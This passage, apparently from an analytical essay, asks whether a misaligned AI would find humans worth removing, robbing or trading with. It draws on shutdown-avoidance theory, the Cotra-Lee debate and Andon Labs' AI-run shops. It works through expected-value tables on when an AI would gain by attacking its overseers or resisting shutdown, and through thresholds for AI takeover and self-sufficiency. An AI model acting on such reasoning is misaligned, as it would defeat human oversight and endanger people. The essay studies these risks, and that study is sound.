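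Thornley's theorems are valid, and the disagreement is about which AI systems they describe. An AI that gives some weight to what people want may well violate the indifference condition, and Thorstad reports that current models often stop resisting shutdown when the instruction is clear. An AI that gives people's wishes no weight would treat a request to shut down mainly as information that v has gone up.

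### People who can build a rival

Even if nobody could switch an AI off, people could still build a rival to it. Nate Soares thinks that even if people alone stood no chance against a superintelligence, it would probably find it easier to get rid of them than to protect everything it owns from whatever they build next.

We can add the risk of a rival AI to the formula. If people have a 2% chance of building a rival that would take half of what the AI could otherwise achieve, the expected loss is 1%. Even 1% of everything within an AI's reach could be a great deal. Unlike the expected loss from an override, this loss doesn't disappear once the AI has secured itself. It lasts as long as people have the knowledge, computers and electricity to build one.

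Soares's comparison leaves out some easier options. Building a powerful AI takes a lot of specialised hardware, and an AI strong enough to get rid of everyone could presumably control that hardware instead. It might also have such a head start that a newcomer could never catch up. How much a head start would protect it depends on how quickly a newcomer could improve, which nobody knows.

If many powerful AI systems already exist, people are no longer the main source of rivals. An AI that went to war with people might win but end up weaker than its competitors, which gives it a reason to avoid war. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, accepts that AI systems with different aims might keep each other in check but says relying on this would make him very nervous. The systems might join forces against people and divide the world afterwards, and they might find it easier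 to verify and enforce agreements with each other than with people.

The argument that people are obstacles because they could build a rival AI is strongest for a single AI that is far ahead of every existing competitor but could still be threatened by a new one. An AI in a weaker position faces more danger from rivals and is less able to prevent them. Attacking people at that stage would also give them a strong reason to build a rival sooner.

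### Land, electricity and computers

People also hold things that an AI could use. In the models by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the only difficulty in taking a resource is physical. But most land, electricity and computing hardware has an owner, who makes it harder to take.

Suppose a data centre is worth 100 to an AI and its owner would sell it for 70. Buying it leaves the AI 30 ahead. Trying to seize it would cost 20 and succeed half the time, which also leaves the AI 30 ahead on average. The AI would do better to buy if the owner defended her property a little better or asked a little less for it, and better to seize it if her guards left.

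Whether people count as obstacles also depends on which resource the AI wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI far stronger than people could still gain by taking only part of what they produce, because people who expect to lose everything flee or stop producing. This reason for restraint applies to crops, machine parts and anything else that people have to keep making. It is much weaker for land, which is still there after its owner has gone.

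Computing hardware matters for all the reasons discussed so far. The AI runs on it, a rival would run on it, and more of it would help with almost any goal. People worried about an AI would also have more reason to guard hardware than any other resource.

### In the way, and worth attacking

By being in the way, the managers lower the factory AI's expected output by 50 pumps, and the AI could deal with this peacefully. It could accept the risk of closure and expect to make 950 pumps. It could offer the managers a concession that reduces output by 15 pumps but cuts the chance of closure to 2%, for an expected 975. Or it could give up the product line causing the trouble and make 970 with no risk of closure.

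Now suppose the AI tries to remove the managers' control by force, and they shut the factory for good if it fails. Even if the attempt used no resources, it would need more than a 95% chance of success to be better than doing nothing, and more than 97.5% to be better than the concession.

A more powerful AI is more likely to win a fight with people, but people are also less of a threat to it. In the next table, the AI loses 10 pumps if it attacks, or all 1,000 if the attack fails.

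| The AI's position | Chance that people stop it | Chance that an attack succeeds | Pumps if it leaves people alone | Pumps if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than people | 10% | 50% | 950 | 490 |
| Able to win, but still vulnerable | 10% | 99% | 950 | 980 |
| Far stronger than people | 0.1% | 100% | 999.5 | 990 |

The bottom row illustrates a common reply to the whole argument. People too weak to resist an AI are also too weak to threaten it, so it gains very little by attacking them. A rich landowner doesn't send armed men after a tenant just because the tenant might one day buy the estate. On these numbers, the danger is greatest in the middle row, where the AI would almost certainly win but people could still do it real harm. An AI might pass through that stage quickly, slowly, or not at all.

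A defender of the argument could say that the bottom row by itself doesn't deserve much weight, because the AI should lose less in an attack as it grows stronger. If it lost less than half a pump, attacking would again be the better choice. People who could never stop the AI themselves might also build something that could. The reply covers only the motive of removing a threat. Weak people who own something valuable are easier to rob than strong ones, and many human societies have lost their land to stronger neighbours whom they did not threaten.

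The reply also assumes that the AI is trying to make pumps. If its overriding goal is to preserve itself, it may be willing to give up almost any number of pumps to remove a 0.1% chance that people stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* presents eliminating people as the extreme case of this reasoning, and predicts that such an AI would probably keep a deal with people only until it could take over. But as AI Impacts notes, an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself.

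Karnofsky counts it as a defeat for humanity even if AI systems don't kill people but only contain them so that they can't interfere. He is less sure of this part of his case than of the rest, and accepts that an AI could have unintended aims without trying to avoid shutdown or gain ever more control. People who want money don't try to take over the world, because they have no way to do it and, in some cases, would think it wrong. Karnofsky expects that advanced AI systems could have a way, and suspects that it would be very hard to reliably train them to have the ethical restraint.

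## What are people worth to an AI as matter, as workers and as trading partners?

If an AI got rid of the managers who might close the factory and the electrician who might shut down a production line, it would also lose the people who pay the electricity bill and keep the line running. How much it would lose depends on whether it wants the matter in people's bodies, the work they do, or something they own and might trade.

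### Fifteen seconds of sunlight

We can put rough numbers on Yudkowsky's line about atoms. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the carbon in every kingdom of life, at a total of about 550 billion tonnes. People account for 0.06 billion tonnes of that, or about one part in ten thousand, according to *The weight of human life on Earth* (Burke, 2018). Burning living matter releases roughly 40 million joules per kilogram of carbon, and sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules per second.

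| | Carbon | Energy if burnt | Sunlight with the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 0.06 billion tonnes | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ joules | 14 seconds |
| All living things | 550 billion tonnes | 2.2 × 10²² joules | 36 hours |

The energy figure for human bodies is so small that errors in the constants hardly matter. It is also an overestimate, because bodies are mostly water, which would take energy to boil off. Bodies are also of little use as raw material, because they are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, and the air and sea hold far more of all three.

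By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures, the plants and other biomass on a square metre of land hold about ten days' worth of sunlight. This agrees with the estimate of a day and a half after adjusting for two facts. Most living matter is on land, which covers less than a third of the planet, and only about half of the sunlight that reaches the atmosphere gets to the ground.

Burning a patch of forest releases only as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land, and an AI could collect it just once. A power station that turned 40% of the heat into electricity would produce the equivalent of four days of sunlight. Solar panels on the same land, converting a fifth of the light, would match that in 20 days and then keep producing electricity. An indifferent AI could still burn the forest before putting up the panels. Soares thinks even a small head start could be worth having if the AI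 wants to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

The forest is cleared in either case, because the panels need the ground it stands on. The same is true of people, whose bodies contain even less energy relative to the sunlight that falls on the land they use. One person's body contains about 300 million joules. The world has roughly 6,000 square metres of cropland and pasture per person, and at ten million joules per square metre a day, that land receives 60 billion joules daily, about 200 times the energy in the person's body.

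An AI that wanted energy would want fields, water, sunlight and sites for industry, and it could kill people by taking those even if it had no use for their bodies. In Soares's most extreme version, the AI encloses the sun to capture all of its light, and the Earth freezes. But an AI that took only a tenth of the world's farmland would do great harm and still leave most people alive, so the outcome depends heavily on how much it wants and how soon.

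### Errands, signatures and exploding eggs

People's work is harder to replace than the energy in their bodies, because software alone can't move physical objects. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can post jobs and pay people to do them. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver more beer when it detected that supplies were running low.

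RentAHuman has attracted far more workers than jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that the site's 303 public listings had drawn 50,953 applications by 20 February. The median pay was $25. Only 37 listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no filled places. An Ars Technica reporter tried to find work on the site for two days and earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

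AI systems also post fewer of the jobs than the idea of the site suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 32.7% of the listings to channels built for software, but a person can use those channels, and an AI can operate the ordinary website. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a later count by the researcher Iman YeckehZaare, in which 87% of 779 listings were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. Nobody outside the company can check these labels, and in the February sample every listing from the software channels was labelled "human". Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs. In Budapest, an artist paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job".

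Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, offers better evidence. It started in 2025 with a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic. By the following summer, its agent Luna was running a shop in San Francisco and another agent, Mona, was running a café in Stockholm. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the lab gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and asked it to start a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a muralist. It also hired two full-time workers, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mona advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed them by phone and decided whom to hire, according to *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026).

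Both agents needed people to do physical work and to tell them about the place. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode, according to the lab's own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Anyone familiar with the kitchen would have known not to buy the eggs. Cameras and better records could supply some of this knowledge, so an AI probably depends on people less for it than for physical work.

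An AI also can't sign a lease. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system grants personhood to an AI that hires people. Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's shop and formally employs the staff. This dependence is narrow, because one company can act as tenant and employer for any number of shops, and an AI that had stopped obeying the law wouldn't need a legal employer.

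Luna has also needed people to help it manage its staff. One of its workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissing the worker only after the lab told it to look up its own rules. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. As of August the shop had made sales but no profit. An agent that forgets its own policies needs a good deal of human help to run a shop, and would need even more to run an economy.

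AI systems depend most on work done by people no AI hires, such as the technicians who replace failed parts in data centres and the line crews who repair the grid after storms. These people work for companies that would lose money if the machines stopped, so an AI benefits without having to arrange anything. How long AI systems will need them depends on what robots and automated factories can do.

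Some of the work people do for AI is valuable to its owners now but reduces the need for those workers later, perhaps to very little. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. RentAHuman's profile on the site of its investor Y Combinator mentions people who collect data for AI and robotics companies.

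People's usefulness gives an AI a reason to keep them around, and an AI could easily get their help. Hundreds of thousands of people have signed up to take orders from software for ordinary pay. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on the site see a description of the task but not its purpose. A misaligned AI that needed a package moved or a machine installed might simply pay someone to do it, even if the job was one step in a plan against the workers themselves.

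### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Even if AI systems come to do every job better than people can, people could still have something to offer. The economist David Ricardo set out the reason in 1817. An essay from May 2026 on the economics website Econlib illustrates his point with a master weaver in Lancashire who was faster than his apprentice at everything, including winding yarn onto bobbins. He still left the bobbins to the apprentice, because every hour he spent on them was an hour away from the loom.

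The apprentice had a comparative advantage in winding bobbins. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another would, even if the other is better at everything. Suppose the electrician leaves the factory and opens a workshop next door. She works eight hours a day, and the factory AI has ten hours of machine time. Each needs eight repairs a day and spends the remaining time making pumps. They agree to trade two pumps for each repair.

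| | Electrician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps made in an hour | 1 | 20 |
| Repairs done in an hour | 2 | 4 |
| Pumps given up for each repair | 0.5 | 5 |
| Result without trade | 8 repairs, 4 pumps | 8 repairs, 160 pumps |
| Result with trade | 8 repairs, 16 pumps | 8 repairs, 184 pumps |

The AI makes pumps twenty times as fast as she does and does repairs twice as fast. It still gains 24 pumps a day by leaving the repairs to her, because each repair would take it a quarter of an hour, long enough to make five pumps. She spends her whole day on repairs, sells half of them, and ends up with four times as many pumps as before.

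Any price between half a pump and five pumps would leave both better off, but the theorem doesn't determine the price. At 0.6 pumps per repair, she would end the day with 4.8 pumps instead of 4. If she needs the value of ten pumps a day to live on, she gains from the trade but still goes hungry. One reply to *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes this objection, arguing that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns.

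Dealing with people also takes time. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a response to an essay by the economist Noah Smith, argues that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to explain it to a person. In the example, each repair the AI buys saves it three pumps, or nine minutes of machine time. If briefing the electrician and checking her work takes longer than that, the AI does better to make the repair itself. The response also points out that slower workers may do worse work. If an AI had far fewer crashes than a human driver, nobody would give the human a delivery van just to save computing power.

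### Will computing power stay scarce?

Smith's 2024 essay applied Ricardo's argument to a future in which AI is better than people at every conceivable task. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people would still have well-paid jobs. He argued that something, such as the supply of chips, will always limit how much AI there is, so the available AI will go to the most valuable work and people will do the rest.

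The Econlib essay makes the same argument. People have limited time and AI systems have limited computing power, so a hospital gains more by having its AI read thousands of scans than by using the same computing power to talk to one patient. But the essay also acknowledges a model by Restrepo (2025) in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills.

If an hour of machine time costs $8 and a machine does four repairs in that hour, nobody will pay the electrician more than $2 for a repair. She does two repairs an hour, so she can earn at most $4 an hour. If machine time falls to $1 an hour, she can earn at most 50 cents. Pumps would be much cheaper by then too, so she might be able to afford plenty of them. But she might not be able to afford food and housing, because they take land and energy that machines can also use.

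The Econlib essay argues that computing can't keep getting cheaper forever. It reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. It compares the 48-nanometre spacing between the gates of today's transistors with the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom, and concludes that chips can become only about 140 times denser. But that figure is a ratio of lengths, and the number of transistors on a chip depends on area, so the factor would be nearer 20,000. Chips also didn't become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from other sources, such as smaller models and better software.

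A stronger argument in the essay is that cheaper computing creates new uses, and this demand keeps computing scarce. This could hold for a long time, but a response to *What about the horses* points out that models of comparative advantage usually assume a fixed number of workers. That is reasonable for people in the short run, but companies can build more AI whenever it earns more than it costs. They will presumably keep building until something else runs short, most likely energy or land.

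Smith saw this problem. He wrote that the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food, and he expected governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting its energy use. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that at this point the case rests on politics instead of economics, which seems right. Smith's reply is reasonable as long as governments can tax the owners of AI systems, but taxes and limits would not protect people from a misaligned AI powerful enough to ignore governments.

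Another response to *AGI will not make labor worthless* goes further and argues that comparative advantage adds nothing to the optimistic case, which depends entirely on doubts about how capable and cheap AI will become. I'd put it less strongly, since comparative advantage does explain why being worse at everything isn't enough to put someone out of work. But the dispute over wages is mostly about the future price of computing, energy and land.

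### When a machine could use the same land

The pump example also assumes that the AI can't take the electrician's workshop. Ricardo's theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, and both sides keep what they own in either case.

Suppose her workshop, house and vegetable plot, with the electricity they use, would support a machine that works ten times as fast as she does for the same eight hours a day. It makes 10 pumps or does 20 repairs an hour. If the AI takes her land, the machine does the AI's eight daily repairs in 24 minutes and spends the rest of the day making 76 pumps, in addition to the 200 the factory makes. The AI could also rent the land for 16 pumps and eight repairs a day, which would leave her exactly as well off as selling repairs did.

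| What the AI does | Pumps a day for the AI | Pumps a day for the electrician |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 160 | 4 |
| Buys repairs from her | 184 | 16 |
| Rents her land and runs the machine | 256 | 16 |
| Takes her land and runs the machine | 276 | 0 |

Comparative advantage guarantees only that an AI does better by buying repairs from her than by leaving her alone. If the AI can build the machine, it makes 92 fewer pumps a day by trading with her than by taking her land, so the gains from trade do little to protect her.

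The difference between taking the land and renting it is much smaller, at 20 pumps a day. If evicting her and keeping her out would cost the AI more than that, it should pay the rent. Her income would then come from owning the land, regardless of her skill as an electrician, and would last only as long as somebody could make the AI respect her title to it.

She would also have to live somewhere else and eat food grown on someone else's field, which is easy for one landowner. But if machines could make better use of every field and every owner rented to them, nobody could buy food with the pumps. The example also leaves out the cost of building the machine, and today nobody can build one that replaces an electrician for what it costs to support her.

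### Ants, horses and bees

Both sides of the debate draw on how people have dealt with weaker creatures. Grace estimated what ants might be worth as employees. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which she prices at around $3, and she allows $5 to draw the ants away from foraging. She estimates that a colony of meat ants can strip some 70 grams a day from a carcass, and perhaps 50 grams of crumbs fall in a small cafeteria. So the ants could clean its floor for about $5, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour. They could also clear pipes and find leaks inside walls, and nobody can force them to do any of this work.

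Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. An ant can't understand an offer and may have no way to remember one. People and an AI wouldn't have this problem. She also points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If the ants in a kitchen could understand that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving, both they and the household would be better off than if the household used poison. A town that stands where an AI wants to build could make a similar deal, since moving the town would leave both sides better off than fighting.

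That makes the ant analogy much less alarming than people usually take it to be, but Grace herself accepts the argument's main limit, which is that ants can do things people can't, while people may eventually have no such abilities to offer an AI. A related and more important difference is that nobody can build a better ant, so an ant that took orders would be valuable, whereas an AI with good enough robotics could build its own cleaners. It would then need nothing from people except for them to be out of the way.

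Soares prefers to answer the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by talking about horses, whose numbers fell dramatically once there were cars. (Since 1890 the number of horses has dropped by about 40% worldwide and about 90% in Europe.) He thinks one big reason people still keep cows is that they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. The remaining horses survive largely because some people enjoy having them around, and he considers it an unsolved problem to make an AI feel that way about people.

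Horses understood people well enough to work with them for thousands of years, and in 1930 a horse still had a comparative advantage in something. It lost its job because the money for its feed and stable would buy more haulage from a truck. The same thing happens to the electrician when a machine can use her land. Defenders of the optimistic case answer that people, unlike horses, can learn new trades and operate machines, and that people own the AI systems and will spend the profits on things other people make. The first answer is good as long as there are trades left to learn. The second assumes that the AI systems do what their owners want, so it can't reassure anyone worried about a misaligned AI.

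The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez offers bees as a more hopeful example. He imagines thoughtful bees in 10,000 BC worrying that humans will become strong enough to wipe them out. Humans did become that strong, but they also learned that bees pollinate crops, which gave them a reason to keep bees alive and even protect them. He argues that a misaligned AI might find people similarly hard to replace, or might keep them in case they prove useful later. Some of the futures he imagines amount to domestication, which he thinks could be comfortable.

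He also argues that greater power doesn't by itself make extermination more likely, because it makes a rival easier to avoid as well as easier to kill. People could probably kill a great many jellyfish, but mostly just swim somewhere else. This is a fair objection to arguments that infer human extinction directly from an AI's strength.

But Brennan-Marquez also argues that most relations between powerful species and weaker ones are peaceful, and he sees no reason to expect anything different from AI. He counts jellyfish and plankton among the weaker species, and they live where few people want to build anything. Species that lived on land people wanted for farms and cities have done much worse, as he acknowledges in the case of the rainforest, and an AI that wanted sunlight and industrial sites would want the places where people live.

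Bees, at least the kinds that beekeepers manage, have done well living among farms because the alternative is expensive. Farmers can pollinate some crops by hand, but this is slow and costs much more than using a hive. A cheap pollinating machine would end that arrangement, even if farmers still liked bees. To end an AI's need for human electricians in the same way, a machine would have to be able to replace a burnt-out motor, climb a pylon after a storm, and build more machines like itself.

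## What physical capability would an AI need before it could do without people?

An AI could be dangerous long before its machines could do those jobs. If the factory AI blacked out the whole region for a month, it would do great harm, but it would also shut itself down, because its electricity comes from the same grid. Suppose instead that it had enough money and influence to make the managers, the police and the electrician obey it. It would still need the electrician to replace its motors. If everyone died, it would survive only if its machines could mend motors, run the grid and build more machines.

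| Threshold | What the AI can do | What it still needs people for |
|---|---|---|
| Doing great harm | Badly damage people or the systems they depend on, at least once | Almost everything, including its own electricity |
| Holding power | Get people to do what it wants and stop them from overriding it | Physical work such as repairs, mining and chip-making |
| Surviving alone | Power, repair and replace its own hardware | Nothing |

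An AI needn't cross these thresholds in that order. Robots that could maintain themselves on a remote island might be able to outlast people even if they would lose a war against them. But today's AI systems run on chips and power grids that people build and maintain, so surviving alone is probably the hardest of the three for them.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a team of three that tried to work out whether an AI could kill every human being. As he explains in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They also set aside any catastrophe that some people would survive. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because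 people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Vermeer's team concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. They considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, although an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but the team couldn't rule out that an AI could do so by deliberately making the planet far hotter. These findings somewhat weakened the hypothesis that AI could not cause human extinction, though Vermeer stresses that every scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none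 could happen by accident.

The team also judged that an AI would need to meet four requirements to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep going without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The first requirement is open to doubt, since in MIRI's scenario of runaway machinery people die from waste heat that nobody intended as a weapon. The last looks firmer, and it means that an AI trying to cause extinction would have to be nearly able to survive alone.

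Critics replied that the study used the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they mean to rule. In May 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had won control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction. The critics also saw no reason why an AI much more capable than the researchers would limit itself to three methods the researchers had thought of.

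Three methods can't represent all possible ones, although nobody can assess a method that hasn't been described. The Rotterdam example is a better objection, since it shows that defeating people can be much easier than exterminating them. But Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, and an AI would need soldiers, police or robots of its own to do the same. Vermeer's findings also don't show that great harm is unlikely, because his team excluded it from the question.

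### If everyone fell over dead

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argued that an AI that killed everyone would be committing suicide, because it would destroy the system that keeps it running. People run the power stations that supply its electricity, and other people make replacements for the grid's many parts when they break. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each step relies on a few key companies in different countries, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down.

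Heninger argues that a very capable AI that relied on working out how to do all of this itself would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested. Even robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't guarantee success, because most people have such hands and still can't make a chip. If the AI practised first, people would probably notice, since it's much easier to see that an AI is running a power grid than that it is lying about its goals. It might instead persuade or force the right people to work for it, but it would need all of them, and they live all over the world.

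An AI might not care whether it survived. Heninger accepts that an AI could kill others and then itself, as some people do. But an AI with no long-term goals would have much less reason to gather resources and get rid of people.

A reader commented that Heninger had overstated the AI's difficulties by never trying to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader wrote that the AI would need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many. Spare parts could change the answer a lot. If an AI ran on a tenth of the world's chips and stored the rest, hardware that wears out in six years could last for up to sixty, as long as chips keep well in storage. Solar panels work for decades with little attention. An AI willing to run on less hardware for a while might therefore need only enough robots to keep a few sites running, but those robots would have to do so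 without human help, even when they failed.

Another weakness in the argument that people would notice the AI practising is that companies may ask it to practise. A power company that wants cheaper maintenance, or a chip-maker short of engineers, would pay for an AI that could do the work. People would see it learning to run the grid, but few would find that suspicious.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in early 2026, partly because she was tired of arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived. If everyone died, these systems would have to repair power lines and buildings just to keep running. They could run some extra copies of themselves by improving their software, but further growth would mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips and building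 power stations to supply them. Eventually they would run short of materials and have to invent replacements.

The milestone covers what people have built as well as what an AI can do. An AI that could run power stations by controlling robots might still not survive without people if nobody had made the robots and people still did the work. Cotra expects little delay between AI being capable of such work and actually doing it. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

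In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee try to find out why their forecasts for self-sufficient AI are so far apart. Cotra thinks it might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee, who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

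#### Hands

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but neither Cotra nor Lee thinks the robots are very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is the software, in which case a better AI could use bodies that already exist. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing.

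Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, brought up an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. She took it to argue that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. She also gave the usual reply, which is that robot hands might combine pressure sensors with infrared, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the ways a camera is worse than an eye.

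On Lee's account, hands matter less than they first seem to. He accepts that very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

#### Repair

Lee is more worried about robots that cost too much to keep running. A prototype might cost a million dollars, work for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot isn't worth having if its elbow motor wears out every week. A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee thinks matching that might take a completely different kind of technology. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers still can't build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

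The number of robots a factory can keep at work depends on how long each one lasts. A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year can keep 50,000 at work if each lasts five years, but only about 190 if each lasts a week and nobody can repair it. If every person had died, robots would have to do the repairs, and those robots would be breaking down too.

Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether he would accept a simple extrapolation if production of good robots were doubling every year. If production started at 10,000 a year and grew at that rate, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, both within Lee's range. They largely agree on how long mass production would take, but disagree about whether anything sold today counts as the start of it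 and how many robots an AI would need.

Lee's experience with delivery robots explains some of his caution. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he can't say exactly why.

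#### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee also imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the missing workers knew details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. An AI that lost these workers would face the same problem, and it could not wait decades unless it had a large store of spare chips.

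Cotra has two answers. Companies may train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable. Or AI systems may become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be large. He guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work, so the remaining workers are there for skills that are hard to write down. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than the factories can make, and will pay to remove whatever slows production.

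That is a good reason to expect automation in chip factories, but a much weaker reason to expect it among their suppliers' suppliers. Collier pointed out that someone also has to mine and move the ore, and that there may be little incentive to train an AI on each of thousands of obscure jobs. For these jobs, Cotra's forecast relies on general-purpose robots that can pick up unfamiliar work, much as language models learned to write both essays and code from the same broad training.

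#### How many people would an AI still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't disagree. She thinks that with millions of robots doing most physical work, the number could fall to a few thousand. Lee doubts it, because people climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings and log forests, and a robot that does 99% of such a job still needs somebody nearby for the rest. If an AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. He thinks thousands would be far too few, but he doesn't know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

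The number of human workers an AI needs matters for takeover as well as extinction. An AI that needs tens of millions has to keep a whole society functioning, while one that needs a thousand could manage with a small group that it had coerced or that had chosen to help it. This is why Cotra wants someone to map the whole production process and count the people in it.

An AI that needed nobody could still be much better off with people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra identifies three points in the automation of an industry. At adequacy, machines can produce at least a little without people. At parity, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left. The invented figures below show how these points would differ for an AI that makes pumps.

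| | Pumps with people and AI | Pumps without people | Pumps without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Adequacy | 1,000 | 20 | 300 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 400 | 300 |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 100 |

An AI that had only just become self-sufficient would survive everyone's death but lose 98% of its output. The potential loss would remain very large for some time afterwards. The AI might accept it if it expected to rebuild quickly and saw people as a serious threat. Otherwise it would do better to keep them working.

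### From guided workers to robot factories

How long that period lasts depends on how fast machines can build more machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, divides the process into three stages. AI systems first direct human workers, then control robots that can do all physical work, including making more robots, and finally use very small machines.

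In the first stage a worker might wear a camera and an earpiece while an AI tells her what to do next. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
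| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken move into physical work |
| All three together | 12, rounded to 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 |

Multiplying these factors probably overstates the gain. Top firms do well partly because they employ good workers, so the first two factors overlap. And twice as many workers wouldn't make twice as many pumps unless they also had more machines and materials. But even a threefold gain would make people more useful to an AI than they have ever been, at a time when the AI was making the decisions.

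The key number in the second stage is the doubling time of the stock of robots and factories. The last doubling in the number of robots took six years. Forethought assumes that AI can control a robot as well as people control their bodies, with hardware no better than today's. It estimates the doubling time under these assumptions in two ways.

One compares what factories are worth with what they produce. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce about $2.6 trillion of value. (The note prints billions, but the ratio is the same.) If all of that output went into new factories and equipment, the stock would double in

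5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of this output, so some of the output would have to pay for robots to do the work. Forethought expects running factories day and night to make up for that expense. It then assumes AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which gives an estimate of between six months and a year.

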